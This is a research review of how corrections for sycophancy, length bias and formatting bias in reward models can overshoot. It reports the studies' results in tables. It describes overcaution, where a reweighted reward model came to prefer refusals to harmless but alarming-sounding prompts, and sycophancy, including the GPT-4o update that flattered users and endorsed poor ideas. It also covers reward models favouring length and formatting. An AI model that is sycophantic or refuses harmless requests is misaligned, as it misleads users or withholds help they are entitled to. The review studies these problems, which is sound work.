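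The models given supervised training on anti-sycophancy examples rejected more than half of the valid corrections. This training isn't a reward correction, but reinforcement learning with GRPO led to almost as many rejections. SMART, the researchers' own method, also uses reinforcement learning. It searches for useful chains of reasoning and rewards both the final answer and each step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. SMART did best on both measures for these two models.

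The comparison leaves out the untreated models, so it can't show exactly how much each method reduced acceptance of corrections. The step-by-step prompt is the nearest substitute for that baseline because it involves no training. The corrections were also weak evidence, because a user who says "I am not sure" without giving a reason may justify only a small update, and a model could reasonably keep an answer it was confident about. The test measures how often models refuse correct corrections, which is different from disagreeing for its own sake.

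In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?". The researchers call changing the answer in this case unsupported yielding. When a model answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer, and they call changing the answer in this case rational updating. They trained four models with DPO on two kinds of preference data. The anti-pressure data favoured keeping a correct answer when the user objected, and the updating data favoured changing a wrong answer when the evidence called for it.

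The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. A fall in yielding is good, and so is a rise in updating.

| Questions | Yielding, anti-pressure data only | Updating, anti-pressure data only | Yielding, both kinds of data | Updating, both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
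| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, the anti-pressure data made the model far less likely to use good evidence. Its accuracy before any pushback also fell by 7 points, so part of the loss may come from general damage to the model. On PopQA both behaviours improved, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

This experiment also tests the idea that one-sided corrective data causes overshoot. Adding pairs in which the model should change its mind reversed nearly all of the damage to updating in Llama-3.1, but on AQuA the model then yielded to pressure more often than before training. Across four models and four sets of questions, the combined data failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases, three of them with Qwen3-8B. That model had yielded only 17% of the time on average before training, and the anti-pressure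 data made it yield more often on every set of questions. Correction may do more harm to models that show little sycophancy to begin with.

Ma and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' neurons. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. This overlap makes it hard to suppress one behaviour without disturbing the other, though it doesn't prove that training can't do it.

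Atwell and colleagues used preference data with a more exact target. Their BayesDPO method shows a model two probability estimates and marks the one closer to the Bayesian answer as preferred. Before training, stating the user's belief shifted the estimates of Llama-3.2-1B by an average of 1.16 in log odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 76%. After training, the shift was 0.70, or from 50% to 67%. Error relative to the Bayesian target also fell. The user's belief still pulled the estimates upwards, so the correction did not make this model contrarian on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead constrains training so that sycophancy doesn't rise above the base model's level.

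### Corrections through prompts and activations

Some studies correct sycophancy without preference training. Their results can't show what a reward correction would do, but they help explain why sycophancy and useful updating are so hard to separate.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a sycophantic model mostly gives too much weight to whatever is in its prompt. They gave four commercial models questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They deferred to the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see their answers, which counts against the idea that models defer to win approval.

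The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. In two open models, they also tried steering, which shifts the model's activations as it answers. The system prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to follow sources described as reliable. Across these interventions, the drop in deference to users correlated with the drop in deference to reliable sources at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. On half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the source right, so some of the lost deference would have been useful.

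A more targeted intervention had the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each open model to zero. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose weights whose removal they predicted would suppress sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and reference works. When the researchers repeated the selection using examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same.

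Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from sycophancy and found that the model also agreed less often with factually correct statements. The steering had passed the standard evaluation, which can miss this side effect because it checks only whether unwanted agreement falls. The steering was partly selective, since it reduced sycophantic agreement much more than factual agreement.

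Prompts can do better than this. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much a model's agreement changes with the slant of the user's wording. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought it close to zero in all six models tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. The second instruction gives the model a way to check whether the user's wording is affecting its answer, whereas a plain warning may only make it discount what the user says.

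### Room to reason

Some apparent conflict between standing firm and changing one's mind may come from limiting how much models can write before their final answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a short or a long response before giving a final answer. Because the challenge contains no information, any improvement comes from the model rethinking the question, so the experiment tests self-correction rather than acceptance of evidence.

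| Model and questions | Reply limit in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
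| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

Longer replies greatly increased the share of wrong answers that the models corrected, and changed the share of right answers they abandoned much less. Whether pushback helps overall also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

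(1 − a) · c − a · k

Pushback therefore helps when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this threshold is 76%. The model started at 66%, so pushback raised its accuracy. A model that started at 85% with the same two rates would have lost accuracy despite being no more sycophantic.

When a model has room to reason, correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones also seem to become more separate inside the model. Lee trained a classifier on the activations to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, as expected if a single tendency to switch drove both behaviours. When replies were long, the classifier did not help predict which right answers would be abandoned once the model's initial confidence was taken into account.

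Lee's attempts at correction were less encouraging. When Lee read off Qwen3-4B's answers immediately, steering reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee didn't repeat this with full replies, so it is unknown whether steering would preserve self-correction in a model that has room to reason. The results also suggest that a policy that learns to reply briefly under a length penalty may correct itself less often, although a model trained to be brief could behave differently from one cut off in mid-argument.

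### Changes in released systems

The best-known sycophancy failure in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. In a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The withdrawal restored the previous version, so it wasn't a correction that could overshoot.

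GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a better example of a correction. According to its system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. About a week after the release, OpenAI made the model warmer after complaints that it felt too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

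Those complaints are not evidence that GPT-5 had become contrarian, because a model can be curt and still agree with everything the user says. A low sycophancy score doesn't rule out contrarianism either, because a model that rejected every claim, true or false, could also get one. Tone and agreement may be hard to adjust separately. Ma and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

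Shapira and colleagues also compared two newer models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 deferred to the user far less often, but it made little distinction between an unsupported opinion and a credible source. It may simply hold its initial answers more firmly, and the comparison doesn't show that this resulted from a correction for sycophancy, in the reward or elsewhere.

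## Does correcting for formatting create a bias against it?

The evidence so far includes no clear case of a formatting correction making a reward model penalise formatting. In the closest case, researchers reweighted a reward model's training data and the model became much more likely to prefer a short refusal to a full answer, but most of that shift seems to come from length. Some corrections aim to give formatting no credit, which may be too little for readers who find it useful. Almost all the evidence comes from testing reward models, not the policies trained on them.

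### How little data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a pattern such as bold type from answers that contained it, then checked which version reward models and automatic judges preferred. They built 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won, counting ties as half a win.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
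| GPT-4 Turbo (as a judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers trained further to remove several biases, though not formatting bias. It favors bold type less than FsfairX does but favors lists more. Zephyr is an ordinary DPO model, yet it prefers answers without bold type, so a preference for plain text doesn't prove overcorrection.

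The same study tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference. The researchers deleted every pair containing the pattern from a training set based on UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which the formatted version won. Adding 0.7% of the data in such pairs, at most a few hundred, raised the win rate of bold type from 57.5% to 88% and that of lists from 51% to 77.5%.

These few pairs probably had such a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The same number of pairs with the labels reversed might train a reward model to penalize formatting just as quickly, although Zhang and colleagues didn't try this. The risk should be greatest for patterns that are rare in the original data.

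Training a policy with a reward model that favoured both bold type and lists amplified that preference. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

### Bringing the preference down to zero

To correct the bias, Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's two-headed reward model, replacing length with the number of bold words or list items. Fewer than 2% of responses contain bold type, so many training batches have none, which makes the correlation the method relies on unstable. To address this, they grouped the formatted pairs together and skipped the correlation loss for batches without any. They also tried deleting all pairs with formatted responses.

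| Correction | Bold wins | List wins | Chat accuracy | Hard chat accuracy | Safety accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Neither correction reversed the preference. With 200 pairs, 49% is indistinguishable from 50%. Deletion made the reward model less accurate because it removed 57% of the training pairs. The two-headed method's loss penalises a correlation of either sign, which partly protects against reversal, whereas a fixed deduction for every bullet point would have no such protection.

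But a win rate of 50% may not be the right target. Zhang and colleagues consider it unbiased because the two versions have the same content. Layout can still help a reader when the words are identical. For example, numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow. The study also found that LMArena voters preferred answers with bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. If people would choose the formatted version of the same text 60% of the time, a reward model at 50% is overcorrected by Bharadwaj and colleagues' definition. Zhang and colleagues didn't report human judgements on their test pairs, so the human rate is unknown. The accuracy figures can't show whether 50% is the right target either, because the researchers excluded pairs in which only one response had the formatting.

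### Reading RM-Bench in both directions

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) can reveal a preference for or against elaborate answers. It contains a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts, with each response written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine pairings of correct and incorrect responses per prompt. Style favours the correct response in the three Easy pairings and the incorrect response in the three Hard pairings, while the three Normal pairings match in style.

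Suppose the correct response leads by 0.5 points on content. The table shows its total lead when a more elaborate style adds or subtracts points.

| Effect of elaborate style | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A reward model that gives style a small credit of 0.3 still gets all three right, so a high Hard score requires only that style doesn't outweigh correctness.

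A reward model could get every Easy pair right just by choosing the more elaborate response, so a successful correction should lower Easy accuracy somewhat. That drop alone doesn't show a reversal. Zhao and colleagues make the same argument about length. Easy accuracy falling below Hard accuracy is a better sign, although it doesn't show that a correction caused the reversal. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested for RM-Bench, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, but they don't link this to any correction.

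The benchmark also mixes formatting with length. In the chat prompts, correct responses average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with Markdown. The gap between plain text and Markdown is larger in the safety prompts, where correct responses average 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown, although the researchers had asked GPT-4o to remove only the formatting.

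In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) target formatting more directly. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to find the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. Their method sets those features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer. Across six reward models, this raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average with little change in overall accuracy.

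The individual results look more like undercorrection than a reversal of the bias. The correction raised one Skywork reward model's Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered its Easy accuracy by 5.0. That model originally scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a gap of about 28 points would remain. Some of that gap must come from length bias, which the method doesn't target.

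### When reweighting favoured refusals

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, produced a clear reversal on one kind of prompt. They started with a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 preference pairs from Skywork's training data. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model.
2. Across those versions, measure how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. This gives an estimate of how putting more weight on a training pair would affect each of the three.
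3. Calculate weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.
4. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs, swapping the preferred and rejected responses wherever the weight is negative.

The target explicitly includes worse performance on Easy pairs. It has no rule for stopping when Easy and Hard accuracy are equal, so the researchers chose the strength by trying several settings. At the main setting, 5.3% of the training pairs had their labels swapped. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

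| Prompts | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmless but alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The same correction therefore had different effects on three kinds of prompt. The reward model still favoured elaborate answers to maths problems, had almost no average preference on chat prompts, and favoured less elaborate answers to harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these alarming-sounding prompts, a helpful answer is correct and a refusal is incorrect. When the helpful answer was the more elaborate of the two, the reward model chose the refusal 48% of the time, up from 4% before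 the correction.

Even on chat prompts, where the Easy and Hard scores were equal, both were about 8 points below the Normal score, so style may still have swayed individual comparisons, but in both directions.

Wang and colleagues traced the reversal to a small group of training pairs. In 2,112 pairs, a full answer was preferred to a refusal and was at least twice as long. The method swapped the labels on 27% of these pairs and gave them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. The low weights in effect removed much of the evidence that a long, helpful answer can be better than a short refusal, and the swapped labels favored the refusal.

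To check this explanation, the researchers reset the weights of those pairs to 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on the alarming prompts recovered from 52.2% to 83.0%, while overall Hard accuracy stayed at about 57%. Hard accuracy on the alarming prompts was still higher than Easy, at 92.8%, so a milder reversal remained.

Length seems to be the main reason the refusal pairs got low weights. When the preferred response was twice as long but the rejected one wasn't a refusal, pairs also had low weights, averaging 0.56. Wang and colleagues estimate that length explains about 60% of the reduction in weight for the refusal pairs. Formatting explains very little. Across all the training data, pairs whose preferred response had more bullet points or headings tended to get slightly lower weights, but this difference nearly disappeared among pairs of similar length.

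A separate run shows that correcting for length alone can reverse the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy. The researchers based the weights only on the difference in word count, with a strength derived from their main method. Over all prompts, Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%. They didn't tune the strength for this run, so a weaker correction might have worked better.

A more detailed target, with separate goals for each of five kinds of prompt, avoided the collapse. The reward model scored 94.6% on Easy and 84.7% on Hard for the alarming prompts. But Hard accuracy over all prompts rose by 10.2 points, compared with 14.2 for the simpler target, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these reward models, so it is unknown whether the reversal would make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests.

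Developers can raise Hard accuracy while losing less accuracy on Easy. A version of Skywork-Llama-8B trained on a larger preference dataset scores 97.6% on Easy and 93.5% on Hard. It usually ranks the correct response higher regardless of style, so there is less need for a correction that trades Easy accuracy for Hard accuracy.

### Style control on leaderboards

The LMArena leaderboard can also adjust for style. Its ratings come from a regression on users' votes, and style control adds the differences in length and Markdown formatting between the two answers. In simplified form, the log odds that model A's answer beats model B's are

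strength(A) − strength(B) + γ · (style(A) − style(B))

where γ is the average effect of style on the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does after adjusting for length.

This adjustment can remove credit for useful structure, because γ doesn't depend on why users preferred the formatted answer. Suppose formatting raises the log odds of being preferred by 0.8 on half of all prompts, such as requests for comparisons or instructions, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.4. One model formats only the answers that benefit from it, and another formats everything. Without style control, both gain about 0.4 on average against a model that writes equally good plain prose.

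With style control and γ at 0.4, the selective model keeps half of its 0.8 advantage on the prompts where formatting helps, for an average gain of 0.2. The indiscriminate model gains 0.4 on those prompts and loses 0.4 on the others, for an average of zero. Style control therefore ranks the two models correctly, but it counts only half of the selective model's real gain. Letting γ vary with the kind of prompt could avoid this.

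Changing the ranking doesn't change any model's behaviour, so the harm would come from developers who train models to do well on it. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that style-controlled scores track the reward model used in training. Among four policies, those trained with reward models that had higher Hard accuracy on chat prompts had smaller score drops when an automatic benchmark controlled for style. But on this measure, a smaller drop is always better, so a policy that wrote paragraphs where readers wanted a table could do well.

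Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift when they ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model and with one corrected for bold type and lists. The correction moved Llama-3-70B down three places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two. They didn't check the new order against human judgements, so the study can't show whether Llama's formatting was just decoration or helped readers.

RM-Bench and the test pairs from Zhang and colleagues can't settle that question either, because neither separates the prompts where formatting helps from those where it doesn't. A better test would include requests where formatting helps, such as comparing three phone plans or resetting a router, and requests where headings would be out of place, such as writing a condolence letter. People would choose between formatted and plain versions with the same wording, as in Sun and colleagues' pairs. If a corrected reward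 model chose the table of phone plans less often than people did, the correction would have gone too far, even if the model still preferred formatting on average.

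## How can overcorrection be detected?

A developer can look for overcorrection in the reward model itself or in the answers it leads to. Scoring a fixed audit set takes little compute and can reveal that a reward model has started to penalise length or confidence. But a correction's effect on a chatbot's answers also depends on the policy, so the developer has to compare answers produced with and without the correction to see whether it makes them worse.

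### Testing the reward model in both directions

Researchers often average the absolute correlation between reward and length. This ignores the correlation's sign, so a reversed bias can look like a smaller one. In one test of Huang and colleagues' fitted-curve method, Skywork-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation went from +0.134 to −0.065. The absolute value roughly halved, but the reward model now tended to score shorter answers higher.

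The sign of the measured bias is enough to detect a reversal, but a milder overcorrection can be detected only by comparing the bias with a target, such as how often people pick the longer of two otherwise matched answers.

A test also needs cases where the response with the feature should score higher and cases where it should score lower. Fein and colleagues tested hedging both ways, so they could see that their correction improved the scoring of wrong answers but worsened the scoring of correct ones. A reward model that always preferred hedging would get 100% on the test with wrong answers and 0% on the one with correct answers.

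A balanced test for length would use four answers to each prompt: a short and a long correct answer, and a short and a long incorrect one. Comparing the two correct answers shows the effect of length when correctness is fixed. Comparing each correct answer with the incorrect answer of the opposite length shows whether a preference for short or long answers can outweigh correctness.

An audit set should also include prompts where detail helps and prompts where it doesn't. Results for the two groups should be reported separately, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average.

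### A correction that passed the wrong test

Lamparth and colleagues tested the fitted-curve method on best-of-N selection, using the five reward models from the padding test. For each AlpacaEval prompt they had 64 answers from a small language model. They fitted the curve on 293 prompts and tested it on the other 512. The correction strength γ was always 1.

The correction seemed to work across all prompts together, where the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts this average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the signed within-prompt correlations, along with results for Fein and colleagues' projection method and for a similar test on GSM8K maths problems.

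| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, fitted curve | AlpacaEval, projection | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, fitted curve | GSM8K, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 |
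| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 |

On AlpacaEval, the fitted curve left all four newer models with a negative length correlation, and three of those correlations were further from zero than before the correction. On GSM8K, the newer models had almost no length effect within problems, and the correction instead gave them a preference for longer solutions.

A likely reason is that harder maths problems need longer solutions and a small model gets more of them wrong. Long solutions would score lower on average across problems, so the fitted curve would slope downwards, and subtracting it would raise the scores of long solutions relative to short ones. The method can therefore wrongly favour either longer or shorter solutions, depending on how the prompts differ.

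A smaller γ would have helped some of these models. If the correlation changes roughly in proportion to γ, about a third of the full correction would have brought Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation on AlpacaEval to zero. A smaller γ would not have helped AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose correlation was already negative.

The researchers also checked the answers that each reward model selected. In the next table, the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected model's selections, so 50% means no change. The GSM8K figures are the percentage of selected solutions that were correct.

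| Reward model | AlpacaEval, fitted curve | AlpacaEval, projection | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, fitted curve | GSM8K, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

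With the fitted curve, the AlpacaEval win rate fell significantly below 50% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B. Most of the changes are small, though, and don't follow the correlations closely. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest reversal on AlpacaEval, yet its win rate rose slightly. The projection brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero and produced the worst win rate in the table, so a within-prompt correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better answers.

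The projection had one advantage in the comparison. Fein and colleagues, who developed it, built its AlpacaEval version from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, so that version targeted the within-prompt effect directly.

### Classifying a correction by its effect on the answers

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies optimised at the same β, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers or the average of any other spurious feature changed.

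| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They use a separate label for corrections whose outcome depends on which audit set the developer used to estimate the bias.

This classification can miss a mild overcorrection because it compares the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one. In the running example, reducing the length slope from 0.5 to zero overshoots the target of 0.2. But zero is closer to the target than 0.5 is, so the answers may still improve, and the correction would then count as a success. Comparing several correction strengths would show that a weaker one does better.

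The classification also counts a change in either direction as substitution. If a length correction made an overconfident policy less confident, that could be welcome, but the correction would still count as a "contaminated" success at best.

### Why no audit score is enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on an audit set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result applies to accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the audit set includes the true quality of every response.

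Their proof uses a simple example. Describe each response by its length, confidence and quality, each measured from its average. The true reward is quality, but the reward model adds all three:

r = length + confidence + quality

In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated. A regression therefore finds a length slope of 1, and the developer subtracts it:

corrected r = confidence + quality

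In the reference policy's answers, each feature has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1, but the features may be correlated. With a Gaussian distribution and this kind of reward, optimising the policy shifts the averages without changing the spread. The average of each feature moves by the sum of its covariances with the features in the reward, divided by β. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in this example, so

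average quality before the correction = [cov(length, quality) + 1] / β

average quality after the correction = 1 / β

change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

When β is 1, the correction raises average quality from 0.5 to 1.0 if the covariance of length and quality is −0.5, but lowers it from 1.5 to 1.0 if the covariance is +0.5. Every audit score is identical in the two cases because the reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same.

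The covariance of length and confidence determines whether confidence changes too. The table shows four reference policies that give the four outcomes.

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
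| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

For example, if a policy rambles when it doesn't know the answer, rewarding length favours its worst answers, and removing that reward helps. But if a policy writes more when it has more to say, rewarding length happens to favour its best answers, even though length has no value in itself.

Some of the loss in the overcorrection case occurs because removing the length term weakens the reward. At the same β, the corrected policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only half that of the uncorrected policy. Lowering β until the two divergences match raises average quality from 1.0 to 1.41 and shrinks the loss from 0.5 to 0.09. In the harmful-substitution case, the same adjustment turns the loss into a gain. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction, because a change in scale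 doesn't affect ranking accuracy.

The theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often they do. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies from different model families.

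The proof also depends on the audit set differing from the reference policy's own responses. If the audit set consists of those responses and β is known, a developer can estimate the average quality and features of the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards without training either policy. For each reward r, the developer weights each response by exp(r/β) and averages the results. This works poorly when the optimal policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because a few responses with very large weights could then determine the estimate.

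### What it would take to be sure

A second theorem shows that one can distinguish the four outcomes given answers from both policies, the true reward and a list of spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on changes in those quantities. The theorem also applies to DPO, since it only requires comparing the two trained policies.

In practice, nobody has the true reward. Correctness is a good substitute on maths problems, but a letter of complaint has no equally clear measure. Even experts may disagree about quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using a shared rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the researchers used interviews to trace some of the disagreement to different clinical frameworks.

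The list of features is also bound to be incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They collected 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length correction that makes the reward favour short answers could therefore also make it favour answers that take the user's side.

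Averages can miss problems as well, so it helps to measure confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

### No paper met the standard

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 papers that propose or test corrections and found that none had enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those five results came from the best-of-N test above. Another 12 reported that the policy's answers improved but didn't check a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the quality of the policy's answers changed. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which a length penalty might well affect.

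Some of the corrections may still have worked. The 12 papers that reported better answers have direct evidence of a benefit but lack evidence about side effects. A developer who wants to know whether a correction overshot may care more about answer quality than about whether the success was contaminated.

The researchers' own best-of-N test didn't meet the standard either. They found two cases where quality fell by more than the sampling error, but they hadn't measured confidence or sycophancy, so they couldn't tell whether these were overcorrections or harmful substitutions.

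Applying the standard to real data also requires deciding how large a change must be to count. By default, Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the sampling error. This makes it easier to conclude from a small study that no other feature changed, while a very large study would pick up trivial changes and rarely show a clean success. Testing many features also produces false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. The researchers accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

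Setting a margin in advance would solve most of these problems. For example, a developer might let average confidence change by at most 2 points and collect enough answers to measure the change that precisely. Lamparth and colleagues also allow margins based on the size of the effect.

A developer could run best-of-N selection with the original and corrected reward models, then compare the selected answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. This would cover the side effects researchers already have reason to expect, and it is much less demanding than trying to rule out every possible one.

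### What length-controlled win rates can hide

Many studies measure improvement with length-controlled win rates, which can hide the damage from making answers too short. Suppose an automatic judge's score rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens, as in the running example, when only 0.2 is justified, and a correction makes a policy's answers 200 tokens shorter than the baseline's but otherwise equally good.

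The judge would prefer the policy's shorter answers 27% of the time. Adjusting for length removes the whole length effect and gives a win rate of 50%, which suggests no loss in quality. A judge who gave length only the weight it deserved would prefer the policy's answers 40% of the time, so quality did fall, but by less than the raw win rate suggests.

Like the fitted curve, the adjustment is learned across all prompts. Fein and colleagues point out that it may therefore not suit prompts where length matters more or less than usual.

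Length-controlled win rates tend to overrate shorter answers. The fitted curve made Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B favour such answers, so their losses in the best-of-N results are probably real. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's small gain is less convincing for the same reason. GSM8K accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a judge's length preference.

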